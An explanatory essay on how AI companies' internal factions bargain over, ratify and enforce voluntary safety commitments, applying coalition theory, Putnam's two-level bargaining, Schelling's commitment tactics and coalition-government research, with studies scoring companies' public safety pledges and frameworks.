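# How AI developers bind their internal factions to safety commitments

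## Factions, commitments and who decides inside an AI company

A safety commitment is an AI company's public promise to spend, limit, delay, disclose or submit to checks for the sake of safety. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google have at various times promised to spend resources on safety research, hold back models that prove too dangerous, send certain decisions through an internal review, or let outsiders inspect their work. Most of these commitments are voluntary. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI, from American sentencing software to the EU's AI Act. Rost judged the laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest of the six in institutional design, but included them because they are the mechanism in operation for the most capable systems.

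Little outside an AI company enforces its safety commitments, so whether they are kept depends mostly on people inside. Journalists write that "OpenAI decided" or "Google refused", which is convenient but often misleading shorthand. A developer employs safety researchers who want more time for tests and salespeople who want the next model out this quarter. Its directors are responsible for its legal purpose, and its investors expect a return. Each of these groups is a faction, meaning a group inside a company that shares an aim and can help or hinder a decision, whether or not its members have organised. A commitment is binding when the people who made it cannot easily drop it once they want to. The questions of how leaders bargain with factions over safety commitments, and whether a board or a chief executive can make one binding, are older than the AI industry.

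### The firm as a coalition

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March described the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and others, whose goals emerge from bargaining among its members. Economists had long treated the firm as a single actor pursuing only profit. The economist Robert Gibbons, a former student of March's, traces the idea's influence in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics* (2019) and quotes its starting point: "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." March had already called the executive a "political broker" in a 1962 article. In his account, the broker cannot end the conflict among members by paying everyone off and getting them to agree on one overarching goal.

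Leaders do make side payments, which are things of value given to a group so that it accepts an agreement it would otherwise reject. Cyert and March listed money, personal treatment, authority and organisation policy among the forms, and thought that a significant number of side payments consist of policy commitments. Gibbons argues that if the members of a firm could write enforceable contracts over every future decision, they could bargain once over a fixed pot and divide it. They cannot write such contracts for most decisions, so a leader wins support by promising to take the firm in a particular direction. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins a majority of the faculty by promising to favour strategy over finance, which rewards the strategy professors but also changes the school's purpose.

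A safety commitment can work in the same way. A promise of computing power for safety research is partly a message to regulators and the public, but it may also be a concession to employees who would otherwise object or leave. Whether a particular commitment served that purpose has to be established case by case. If it did, its durability depends on whether the leader still needs those employees' support.

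Cyert and March thought that firms never finish reconciling their goals. According to *Content and process* (2023), a review of the research that followed them, conflict arises wherever people must decide jointly but differ in their goals or in how they see the situation. Growth removes neither condition, and because contracts are incomplete, old settlements keep being reopened. Firms instead reach a "quasi-resolution". They delegate, so that each unit pursues its own goal. They attend to goals one after another, so that incompatible demands seldom come up at the same time. They also keep slack, meaning resources beyond the minimum needed to keep everyone in the coalition. An AI developer with computing power to spare can give its safety team a generous share and still train the next model on time. When chips run short, the safety team and the team training the model must compete for the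 same machines, and their existing disagreement becomes visible.

Financial concerns do not always override safety. The same review describes a study by Gaba and Greve (2019), which found that low profitability made airlines respond more strongly to safety problems by replacing aircraft models with poor safety records, even though replacement is expensive. Gaba and Greve argue that a firm with several problems prioritizes whichever goal it sees as essential to survival, and an accident could put a weak airline out of business. How far this applies to AI depends on who is harmed and when. A crash drives away an airline's own passengers, but the harm from an AI model might fall on people who aren't the developer's customers, or emerge long after release, which would make the survival motive much weaker.

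The coalition view also changes what it means to be in charge. Gibbons observes that most economic models leave out orders altogether and assume that whatever the boss decides happens. He contrasts these models with the management writer Chester Barnard's 1938 remark that good executives do not issue orders that people cannot or will not obey. Later economists distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the outcome. Real authority depends partly on information. Cyert and March expected units to slant what they report upwards to steer decisions, and expected the recipients to discount it accordingly. At an AI company, a test result on a new model usually reaches the chief executive through people who care about the decision it will inform.

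### Leaving and speaking up

Members of a coalition who dislike its direction can leave, or they can stay and try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses "exit" and "voice" in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit is simple, but leaders learn little from it about what was wrong. Voice lets members explain their reasons, but it takes more effort and needs somebody willing to listen. A believable threat to leave makes a complaint harder to ignore. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, so the organisation loses its best critics.

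The founding of Anthropic is the AI industry's standard example of exit. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI colleagues. He later came close to saying that voice had stopped being worth the effort. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people one trusts and pursue one's own.

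The departure probably both weakened and strengthened the position of safety advocates at OpenAI. It removed a group of senior people who had pressed safety concerns from the inside, and it created a competitor that product teams could point to when they argued for speed. But it also created a well-funded employer for anyone who later shared those concerns, which made the next threat to leave more credible. It is hard to establish which effect was largest. The people who left took their expertise but no votes, chips or contracts, so they had to find their own investors and build a new coalition.

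### What each group wants and what it controls

The main groups in an AI developer differ in what they can withhold as much as in what they want.

| Group | What it tends to want | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Time, computing power and authority to test models and hold back dangerous ones | Scarce expertise, test results that a launch relies on, the threat to resign or speak publicly |
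| Researchers and engineers who build the models | Computing power, technical progress, credit for their work | Scarce talent and the pace of development |
| Product and sales teams | Early, frequent releases that customers will pay for | Launch plans, customer relationships, revenue forecasts |
| Founders and chief executives | Technical leadership, growth, influence, in some cases safety itself | The agenda, budgets, appointments, sometimes votes |
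| Directors | Fidelity to the company's legal purpose, protection from liability | Legal duties and the power to dismiss the chief executive |
| Investors and suppliers of computing power | A return on capital, continued demand for chips and data centres | Money, hardware, and votes where their shares carry them |

The groups in the table overlap, so job titles are a poor guide to who will side with whom. Safety staff usually hold equity, so a delay they think is right may also lower the value of their shares. Engineers who build the models may think the risks are grave. Founders may hold strong views on safety, and Anthropic's leadership began as a dissenting group at another company. A cloud provider can be an investor, supplier and competitor at once. Allegiances also vary by issue. A researcher who would resign over a military contract, for example, may not care about the rules for publishing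 test results.

All this limits what a leader can promise to outsiders. A chief executive who strikes a deal with a government or a rival needs terms that enough of these groups inside the company will accept. Bargaining theory calls this acceptance "ratification" and the range of acceptable terms a "win-set".

### Four kinds of commitment, and the problem they share

Safety commitments fall roughly into four kinds, according to what the company promises.

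- Resources: in 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to research on controlling future AI systems.
- Capability thresholds: OpenAI undertakes to halt further development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.
- Procedures: under the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic's staff had to send reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and a designated safety officer.
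- Disclosure or outside access: OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models directly.

An outright ban on some use, such as Google's 2018 pledge on weapons, is most like the thresholds. It is a limit that applies from the first day.

Different kinds of safety commitments become hard to keep at different times. A promise of resources requires the company to give something up every month, and the team that should receive them knows at once if they don't arrive. Thresholds require almost nothing until a model approaches them, and then the company must meet all its obligations at once, perhaps in the week of a planned launch. A procedure is easy to follow as long as the reviewers agree with the executives. Disclosure is the easiest commitment for an outsider to check, at least when the promise specifies what the company must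 publish and by what date.

The problem common to all four is the gap between making a promise and having to keep it. Suppose a promise brings a company a benefit *R* when it makes it (recruits, goodwill among legislators, a calmer staff) and will cause a loss *C* if some triggering event, with probability *p*, happens. Making the promise is worthwhile if *R* > *pC*. With a one-in-twenty chance of the event, that holds even when the loss would be ten times the benefit. Once the event happens, the company has already collected *R* and faces the whole of *C*. Keeping the promise is now worthwhile only if *B* > *C*, where *B* is the loss from breaking it, and this may not hold even though *R* > *pC* did.

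This still treats the company as one actor. In a coalition, *B* (the loss from breaking a promise) and *C* (the loss from keeping it) fall on different people. Investors and product teams lose the most from a delayed launch. Safety staff bear much of the loss from a broken promise, and they can pass some of it on by resigning or talking to the press. The commitment problem is that a promise that suited everyone when it was made may later suit nobody with power, if the safety staff have by then left or lost their influence over the decision. The remedies all raise *B* or give the decision to somebody for whom *C* is small. California's SB-53, a state law on frontier AI, raises *B* modestly, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own safety framework. This is the published document in which a developer states which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and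 who decides. The fine is small compared with the cost of delaying a major model, and Stelling and colleagues add that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

They also report events at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that at least look like the commitment problem. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July it released Grok 4, a model whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded those thresholds. The final framework, in August, had no such thresholds, and in many places "would" had become "may". A draft is not binding, and a company may have good reasons to revise a threshold it set badly. But xAI gave no clear justification for its changes, so outsiders could not tell whether it was correcting a mistake or weakening its commitments.

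### How well companies keep their public promises

The broadest evidence concerns pledges to the White House. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on matters such as adversarial testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the pledges, and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two scorers independently assessed the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 75.6% of them, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

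The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%) and Google (76.7%), and Apple came last with 13.3%. Of the eight commitments, security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, had the lowest average score. The paper gives that average as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. The difference matches the effect of changing Palantir's score from zero to full marks, and the paper uses both scores in different places. With either score, most companies had published nothing that earned a point.

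One indicator that bears directly on factions covers the companies' promise to empower their trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues gave a company the point if it named such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, earned it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two highest scorers overall, did not. These companies seem to find it easier to publish test results than to document that a safety team has any power.

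A zero in this study means that the scorers found too little public evidence that a company had kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Companies may do more than they disclose, and they have a decent reason to say little about the security of their weights. Other scores are too high. Companies that make no audio or image models received full credit for watermarking them, which raises the average. Meta earned its point for protecting children by partnering with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The scores also cannot show whether a pledge led a company to do anything it would not have done anyway.

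Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, assessed the companies' safety promises. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies undertook to publish safety frameworks. Twelve had done so, and six other signatories had not. The team scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores against that standard are unsurprising, because aviation has had decades to develop its practices. It is more telling that a framework combining the best provisions already written into the twelve would have scored 54%.

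The gap between that ceiling and the median was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who oversees them. Most frameworks had no firm commitment to stop development if safeguards failed, and they typically left final decisions to executives. OpenAI's framework gave "Leadership" all final decisions, including whether to accept remaining risk. Anthropic's gave the final decision to the chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored well on oversight by a board committee. Anthropic's scores are for its policy as of May 2025, before it was rewritten in February 2026.

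Both studies rely on public documents rather than direct observation of the bargaining inside companies. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework describes a process, but could not test whether the process works or whether anyone follows it. They acknowledge that a company with careful practices and a thin document could score below one with careless practices and a detailed document. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third of the twelve. Frameworks can also become less informative about the inside of a company. Version 2.0 of the framework from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, named three internal councils involved in its safety decisions, while version 3.0 refers only to the "appropriate governance function".

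## The two-level bargaining model and the enforcement of coalition agreements

Outsiders see little of the bargaining inside AI companies, but political scientists have studied similar bargaining in governments for decades. A head of government who signs a treaty needs legislators, ministries and interest groups at home to accept it. Parties that govern together need a way to enforce their agreements with one another. Two-level bargaining theory mainly explains how leaders reach agreements, while research on coalition government focuses more on how partners keep them.

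### Bargaining at two levels

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) begins with the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national output. President Jimmy Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil, and Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, pledged new efforts to reach 7% growth. The three governments carried out nearly everything they had promised.

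Putnam argues that foreign pressure worked at Bonn because a faction in each capital already wanted the policy and had been losing the argument. Officials in Schmidt's own office favoured a stimulus but could not overcome the finance ministry, the bankers and the smaller party in the coalition. Schmidt acted reluctant to the end, and only his closest advisers suspected that he privately agreed with the foreigners. American officials sometimes asked other governments to press Washington harder about oil imports. Putnam thinks neither the foreign pressure nor the domestic minority would have been enough alone, though he concedes that it is hard to know what the governments would have done without the summit.

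In two-level bargaining, a leader must reach an agreement with an outside party and also win acceptance for it from groups at home. Putnam calls the talks between leaders Level I and the discussions within each side Level II. He uses "ratification" for any decision at Level II, formal or informal, that the agreement needs to take effect. This may be a vote, such as the two-thirds majority that a treaty needs in the US Senate. But if a government promises the International Monetary Fund an austerity programme and the country's unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has also failed, even though nobody voted.

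A side's win-set is the set of agreements with the other side that its domestic groups would accept. Those groups can only say yes or no, because any amendment reopens the talks. They therefore compare the agreement with having none, not with the one they would have written. The leaders can make a deal only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but each was rejected in London or Buenos Aires for domestic reasons.

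### What makes a win-set large or small

Groups that lose little if talks fail have little reason to accept an unattractive deal, so they shrink the win-set. In Putnam's example of a strike vote, workers from households with two wages should be readier to walk out than sole earners. Likewise, an AI company's sales team might reject any launch delay if the alternative is launching on time, but accept a moderate delay if the alternative is a strict new law.

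Ratification also depends on the kind of disagreement at home. When everyone wants the same thing and differs only over how much to risk for it, as hawks and doves do in arms talks, the leader can improve the odds of ratification by winning more of it in the negotiation. In other cases, a concession that wins over one group drives away another. Putnam points to the Versailles Treaty, which some Americans opposed as too harsh on the losing side and others as too lenient.

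The second kind of disagreement can make an outside deal easier to reach. Putnam illustrates this with two possible agreements, X and Y. In his example, 45% of an organisation's members would accept X but reject Y, another 45% would accept Y but reject X, and the remaining 10% prefer Y but would accept either. Both agreements could pass with 55%, so the leader can accept whichever one the other side prefers. If 90% would instead accept X but reject Y, only X could pass. A company divided in this way may therefore be easier to deal with than a united one.

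Ratification rules can change the win-set even when nobody's opinion changes. A two-thirds requirement allows fewer agreements to pass than a simple majority does. Strong party discipline enlarges the win-set, because the leader can count on votes for a wider range of terms. Politically heated issues shrink it by drawing in people who worry less about the talks failing, which is one reason diplomats like secrecy.

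Leaders can also try to enlarge the win-set. Before the vote on the Panama Canal Treaty, Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects, among other inducements. Such side payments are most useful when they go to someone whose support is in doubt, because they are wasted on a firm supporter and probably on a firm opponent.

A leader may also gain something from an international agreement that no domestic bargain could have produced. At Bonn, the prospect of export jobs from faster growth abroad could win over Americans who disliked higher oil prices. Putnam calls this synergistic linkage. AI developers can use it too, because a product team that would refuse to delay alone may accept a delay that also holds back a competitor, and only an outside agreement can offer that.

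### Two ways to break an agreement

Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a leader breaks an agreement because they no longer want to keep it, from involuntary defection, in which the leader breaks it because they cannot get people at home to carry it out. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a method of valuing imports for customs, but Congress never ratified the change. The other governments did not get what they had bargained for, even though the negotiators had not cheated.

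A fine or a damaged reputation may deter a leader who could keep a promise but is tempted to break it, but it is much less effective when the leader has lost control of the people who must act. Before signing, the other side therefore needs evidence that the leader can deliver. Carter's negotiators spent much of the Bonn talks persuading their partners that the president faced severe limits at home on energy but could still do what he promised.

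Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of defection has happened, and the leader has a motive to mislead them, because being blocked by one's own side looks better than changing one's mind. Putnam thinks concern for reputation limits the use of this excuse somewhat, but he leaves open how far a negotiator's reputation carries over to the organisation, and vice versa.

### Schelling's claim that weakness can be strength

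A narrow win-set makes a deal less likely, but it may also improve the terms for the side that has it. Putnam took this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who would like to pay $16,000. If the seller knows both figures, the buyer will struggle to convince him that $16,000 is the limit. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would leave him worse off than not buying. He can prove this to the seller, who must then accept $16,000 or keep the house.

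A board of directors can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling's buyer might be an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. Union officials do something similar when they stir up their members before wage talks. If the members believe they can get $2 an hour, the officials may lose their positions by accepting less, and the employer knows it. Schelling described the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

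The tactic works only if the other side sees the constraint, believes in it, and can still concede. If both sides bind themselves to incompatible terms, they reach a stalemate. A third party may also be able to cancel the commitment. In the house example, the seller can offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, in which case the third person collects nothing. This kind of commitment holds only as long as whoever has the power to cancel it refuses to do so. An AI company that hands a safety decision to its board has the same weakness if executives can persuade or replace the directors.

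The essay's evidence is reasoning and familiar examples. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls having the idea as a graduate student and then seeing it at work continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. That is a practitioner's impression, and Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using the tactic deliberately or by accident.

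### An example with two AI companies

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, negotiate over how many weeks to delay their next models to allow more time for safety tests. At A, the safety staff will accept any delay of at least 6 weeks. They would rather have no deal than a shorter delay, because a token delay would let both companies claim to have acted. A's product team will accept at most 10 weeks, and its finance department at most 14. B will accept anything from 12 to 20 weeks.

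| Delay in weeks | Safety staff | Product | Finance | If all three must agree | If two of three suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | No | Yes | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| 6 to 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| 11 to 14 | Yes | No | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| 15 or more | Yes | No | No | Fails | Fails |

If A's chief executive needs the support of all three groups, A's win-set runs from 6 to 10 weeks. B will not go below 12, so no deal is possible. If the support of any two groups is enough, A's win-set runs from 0 to 14 weeks and overlaps with B's between 12 and 14. The two leaders can then sign a deal at 13 weeks, with A's safety staff and finance department in favour and its product team against.

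The product team controls launches, however. It might release the model in week ten, or give it to large customers early and call that a preview, and the chief executive might be unable to prevent it, which would be involuntary defection. On paper A needed the support of any two groups, but in practice it needed the product team and one other. Its real win-set therefore ran from 0 to 10 weeks and never overlapped with B's. If the chief executive could have held the product team to the deal but decided in week ten that the delay was costing too much, the defection would be voluntary, though B would see the same early launch in both cases.

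A side payment might rescue the deal. A's chief executive could promise the product team a bigger marketing budget, or first claim on computing power after the launch, if it moves its limit from 10 to 13 weeks. The same offer to the safety staff would achieve nothing, since they already support the deal. B could also help. If A's product team mainly fears that B will launch first, B could let A verify that B's model is still unreleased. Sebenius (2012), in *Level II Negotiations*, collected cases in which negotiators helped the other side deal with its internal opponents. He argued that this approach works for companies as well as governments, since an entrenched management can block a merger much as a legislature can block a treaty.

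Suppose that B will accept anything from 4 to 20 weeks and prefers a long delay. If two of A's groups suffice, the win-sets overlap from 4 to 14 weeks, and B could get as many as 14. If all three groups must agree, the overlap is 6 to 10 weeks, and B could get at most 10. Leaders who split the difference would settle on 9 weeks in the first case and 8 in the second. A's narrower win-set shifts the terms in its favor because its chief executive can truthfully say that 11 weeks would not win internal approval.

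Schelling's advantage benefited A's product team at the expense of its safety staff, who would have been content with 14 weeks. The advantage would vanish if the product team cut its limit to five weeks, because no delay would then satisfy both the product team and the safety staff, and the talks would fail.

All this assumes that each leader understands the other's factions, which is usually not the case. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn were generally wrong about politics in the other capitals. A leader therefore has reason to exaggerate the opposition at home, but one who exaggerates too much will seem unable to get any deal approved. Ideally, the leader convinces the other side that the current deal is certain to pass and that a deal slightly better for the other side would fail.

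### The leader's own aims

So far A's chief executive has been a messenger without opinions, a simplification that Putnam starts from and later drops. Leaders negotiate to raise their own standing, to tip the balance at home towards policies they already favour, or because they believe in the agreement. They also hold a veto in practice, because a deal they dislike will rarely reach the groups who would have accepted it. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80% of the American public and the Senate supported the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could accept those reservations. President Woodrow Wilson refused them, and the treaty failed.

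Existing alliances also limit leaders. A leader who has built support from some groups will hesitate over a deal that depends on different ones, even if the deal could pass. An AI executive whose position depends on investors and product managers may avoid a safety agreement that the research staff would support enthusiastically. The obstacle is the difficulty of changing allies, which can't be seen by counting votes.

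### Bargaining within one's own side

Putnam built on an older theory that concerned companies directly. In *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), Richard Walton and Robert McKersie described four processes in any negotiation between a union and an employer. The sides divide whatever is fixed in amount, look for solutions that benefit both, and influence how they feel about each other, while each side also negotiates internally. The theory calls this last process intraorganizational bargaining, and *Negotiating Transformation* (Cutcher-Gershenfeld, McKersie and Walton, 1989) defines it by its purpose, which is to reach consensus within each group. Walton and McKersie's theory is the earliest close application of two-level reasoning to firms, and it treats management, like the union, as internally divided.

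Mayor, in *Remembering Robert McKersie, who reshaped how we understand negotiation*, reports that the first drafts of the book had nothing about internal negotiation. McKersie credited the idea to his part in Chicago's civil rights movement, where militant and conciliatory factions had to settle their differences before they could deal with employers. He then followed talks between the United Auto Workers and the manufacturer International Harvester. He could not sit in on the union's strategy sessions, so he persuaded one of its representatives to brief him after each one. The theory therefore rests partly on close but second-hand accounts of private meetings.

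A negotiator in this theory occupies a "boundary role". Druckman's *Boundary Roles* describes the negotiator as pulled between the opponent's expectations and those of their own party, and having to watch both. Walton and McKersie distinguished conflicts over how hard to push from conflicts between groups with different priorities. Putnam's distinction between hawk-dove disputes and divided interests follows theirs.

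They also described ways to manage one's own side. A respected leader can draw on goodwill. Walter Reuther of the auto workers did this with his profit-sharing plan, which some members said they would go along with even though they admitted that they neither understood nor agreed with it. A negotiator can also show members the facts so that they lower their own expectations. The US government did this in the 1970s by setting up private-sector committees that brought industry groups close to the trade talks. An AI company could do the same by putting product managers on the panel that reviews dangerous test results.

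Some of this management is staged. Sebenius repeats a prominent labour negotiator's story about contract talks in which both sides knew from the start what terms were feasible. Because a quick settlement would have made the union's members suspicious, the negotiators shut themselves in a room until the early hours, ate and drank well, and occasionally shouted and banged the table so that people outside would hear. The members got the same contract they would have got anyway, but were much more likely to accept it.

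Once both sides accept an agreement, they still have to carry it out. Cutcher-Gershenfeld and his co-authors, writing about American industry in the 1980s, observed that older labour contracts mostly set wages and job rights in precise terms and took little further effort to implement. Newer agreements often stated shared intentions about quality, flexibility or job security, and depended on trust and continuing support within both parties. The evidence was preliminary and came from a small number of cases, but the contrast applies readily to safety commitments. "We will publish a test report before each release" is close to the older kind, while "we will take safety seriously as capabilities grow" is an extreme form of the newer kind.

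Agreements that depend on support also depend on individuals. *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management* (Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar, 2015) describes a federal agency whose deputy counsel championed new ways of settling workplace disputes. Some line managers saw the policy as a way to second-guess their decisions. The resulting turf war drove her out, and the agency's commitment weakened after she left. Lipsky and colleagues admit that most knowledge about which department should run such policies comes from case studies and practitioners' experience, so the example shows that this can happen but is weak evidence of how often it does.

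### How coalition partners hold one another to a bargain

Putnam listed the party leaders in a multiparty coalition among the negotiators his model might describe. Coalition partners are worth examining because they must enforce their agreement for years without a court to do it for them. They will compete for votes at the next election, and each ministry is headed by a politician from one of the parties.

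In *Making and Breaking Governments* (1996), Michael Laver and Kenneth Shepsle assume that the minister in charge of a department controls its policy. A conservative finance minister's promise to deliver a socialist budget is not credible, because the minister has the staff, the information and the power to draft proposals. If they are right, a coalition's written promises do little to constrain policy. Parties therefore bargain over who gets which ministry, and that allocation determines policy. On this view, an AI company's real safety policy would depend on who runs launches and who allocates computing power.

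Other researchers doubted that parties would give their partners so much freedom. Wolfgang Müller and Kaare Strøm's *Coalition Governments in Western Europe* (2000) collects country studies of how postwar coalitions in 13 countries formed and governed. Most of these coalitions had written agreements, which varied enormously in length and dealt far more with policy than with the division of posts. Parties would hardly spend weeks on such texts if ministers could simply ignore them, but this is an inference about motives and doesn't show how often ministers complied.

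Robert Thomson and colleagues measured compliance more directly in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017), tracking over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. Parties that governed alone were the most likely to keep their pledges. Within coalitions, a party was more likely to keep a pledge if it held the office of prime minister, or if another governing party had made a similar pledge. Because parties made these pledges to voters rather than to coalition partners, the study does not isolate the effect of a coalition agreement. It does suggest that a coalition is more likely to keep a promise when more than one member wants it.

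Parties can also put one of their own people inside a partner's ministry. In *Keeping Tabs on Partners* (2001), Michael Thies compared appointments in Germany, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands to see whether junior ministers, the second-ranking politicians in a department, came from a different party than their minister. In every country except Germany, parties used these posts to shadow one another's ministers more often than chance would explain. A junior minister usually cannot overrule the minister, but can warn the coalition partners before a decision becomes final.

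Parliament is another check on coalition partners. *Policing the Bargain* (2004), by Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg, found that the German and Dutch parliaments examined government bills for longer when the coalition partners disagreed more about the subject. Their later article, *Coalition Policymaking and Legislative Review* (2005), counted legislators' changes to the text of some 300 bills and found more in those that divided the partners. Their book *Parliaments and Coalitions* (2011) extended the comparison to five countries. The pattern was clear where parliamentary committees were strong, but much weaker in France and Ireland, where the government controlled proceedings more tightly.

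These results count against the strongest version of Laver and Shepsle's assumption. Ministers propose what their own party likes, but partners with the staff and the legal power to amend a bill can pull it back towards the agreement. The checks depend on information as much as on votes, since partners need to learn what a minister is planning while they can still change it. The studies cover legislation, where bills and amendments leave a public record, but much of what a ministry does leaves no such record.

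A partner may also be able to block change altogether. George Tsebelis uses the term "veto player" for a person or body whose consent is needed to change existing policy. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argues that change becomes harder when there are more veto players and their preferences are further apart. He had tested this argument in a 1999 article on laws about working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991, and found that governments whose parties were far apart ideologically passed fewer significant laws.

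Suppose an AI company now spends eight weeks testing each model. The product team would like two weeks, the finance department four and the safety staff twelve. If all three have a veto, the period stays at eight weeks, because the safety staff will block any cut and the other two will block any increase. If any two of the three can decide, product and finance will cut the period to something like four weeks. In this example, the finance department's veto adds no stability, because its preference lies between those of the other two. Giving a veto to another group with the same preference as the product team would not add any either.

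A veto protects whatever policy already exists. Once a company has adopted a safety commitment, a veto for the safety staff helps preserve it. Before then, the product team can use its own veto to block the commitment. The default when they disagree also matters. If a launch needs approval, disagreement stops it, but if it goes ahead unless somebody objects in time, the safety staff have to act to stop it.

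Finally, a partner can threaten to bring down the government by leaving it. Arthur Lupia and Kaare Strøm analysed this threat in *Coalition Termination and the Strategic Timing of Parliamentary Elections* (1995). In their model, a party weighs its electoral prospects against the offices it would give up, and its partners may offer better terms to keep it, so good polls alone do not lead it to force an election. The threat can therefore change policy without anyone carrying it out, provided the party making it could tolerate leaving.

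Olaf Scholz's government in Germany illustrates several of these devices and their limits. Three parties signed a coalition agreement of nearly 180 pages in 2021. In November 2024 they fell out over the budget, Scholz dismissed his finance minister, Christian Lindner, and Lindner's Free Democrats left the government. In the election that followed, the Free Democrats won 4.3% of the vote and lost all their seats. Neither the length of the agreement nor the prospect of heavy losses kept the coalition together once money ran short.

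### Factions inside parties

A party that signs a coalition agreement is itself a coalition. Putnam noted that its leaders may need their members to ratify the agreement, and Germany's Social Democrats have made this formal. In 2018 they put a coalition agreement to a postal ballot, and 66% of those who voted accepted it. Factions can also undo a deal without a formal vote. When the IMF negotiated with Italy in 1977, its representative consulted the unions and left-wing leaders and reshaped the proposal to win their support. The Communists backed it at first, but quarrels between the party's moderates and doctrinaires then destroyed that support.

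Faction leaders usually lack a minister's formal powers, so they rely on votes the party leader needs and on threats to replace that leader or, sometimes, to split the party. Party leaders respond with posts, policy concessions and pressure. The factions of Japan's long-ruling Liberal Democratic Party were organised enough for the political scientist Michael Leiserson to analyse them in 1968 as though they were parties in a coalition, bargaining over cabinet posts.

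*Government Coalitions and Intraparty Politics* (Laver and Shepsle, 1990) argues that if ministers control policy and a party contains people with different views, the choice of minister is itself a commitment. A party that appoints its most committed environmentalist as environment minister shows its partners more about what it intends to do than it could with a paragraph in an agreement. For the same reason, the appointment or departure of a company's head of safety may be better evidence of its intentions than a revised policy document.

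Two British prime ministers tried different ways of winning over rebels in their own party. In July 1993 Conservative rebels helped to defeat John Major's government by eight votes in the House of Commons over part of the Maastricht Treaty on European union. The next day Major left the treaty unchanged but made the issue a vote of confidence, so that another defeat would have meant a general election, and he won by 40 votes. Theresa May tried a side payment instead. Her agreement on leaving the European Union was rejected by 432 votes to 202 in January 2019, with 118 Conservatives joining the opposition. In March she offered to resign if her party passed it. Many rebels then supported the agreement, but 34 still voted against it, and it was defeated again, this time by 58 votes.

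### The nearest counterparts in companies

Most of these devices have a recognisable equivalent in an AI company. At OpenAI, for instance, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews risk findings and advises the company's leaders, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's safety decisions.

| Device in coalition government | What it does for the partners | Nearest company counterpart |
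|---|---|---|
| Written coalition agreement | Fixes terms in advance and makes a breach easier to see | A safety framework or a written promise of resources |
| Control of a ministry | Gives one party the decisions in its field | Control of launches, computing power or security |
| Junior minister from another party | Warns partners of a minister's plans | A safety officer inside a product division who reports to someone outside it |
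| Parliamentary scrutiny | Lets partners question and amend a minister's proposals | Review by an internal group or a board committee |
| Veto | Stops a change that a partner rejects | Required approval for a launch or for a change of policy |
| Threat to bring down the government | Makes a breach costly for everyone in office | Threats of mass resignation, or an investor's threat to withhold money |
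| Membership ballot or factional revolt | Tests whether a leader's own side accepts the deal | A staff petition or a refusal to do the work |

### What the models assume

Putnam's model and the work on coalitions simplify in ways that matter when they are applied to companies. Their main assumptions are these:

- Each side has one chief negotiator, who is the only formal link between the outside talks and the groups at home. In the simplest version this person has no aims of their own.
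- Observers can identify the groups at home, say what each would accept, and treat those preferences as fairly stable. Putnam relaxes this when he allows foreign pressure to change minds.
- The agreement needs somebody's acceptance at home. A leader who can simply give orders has no Level II to worry about.
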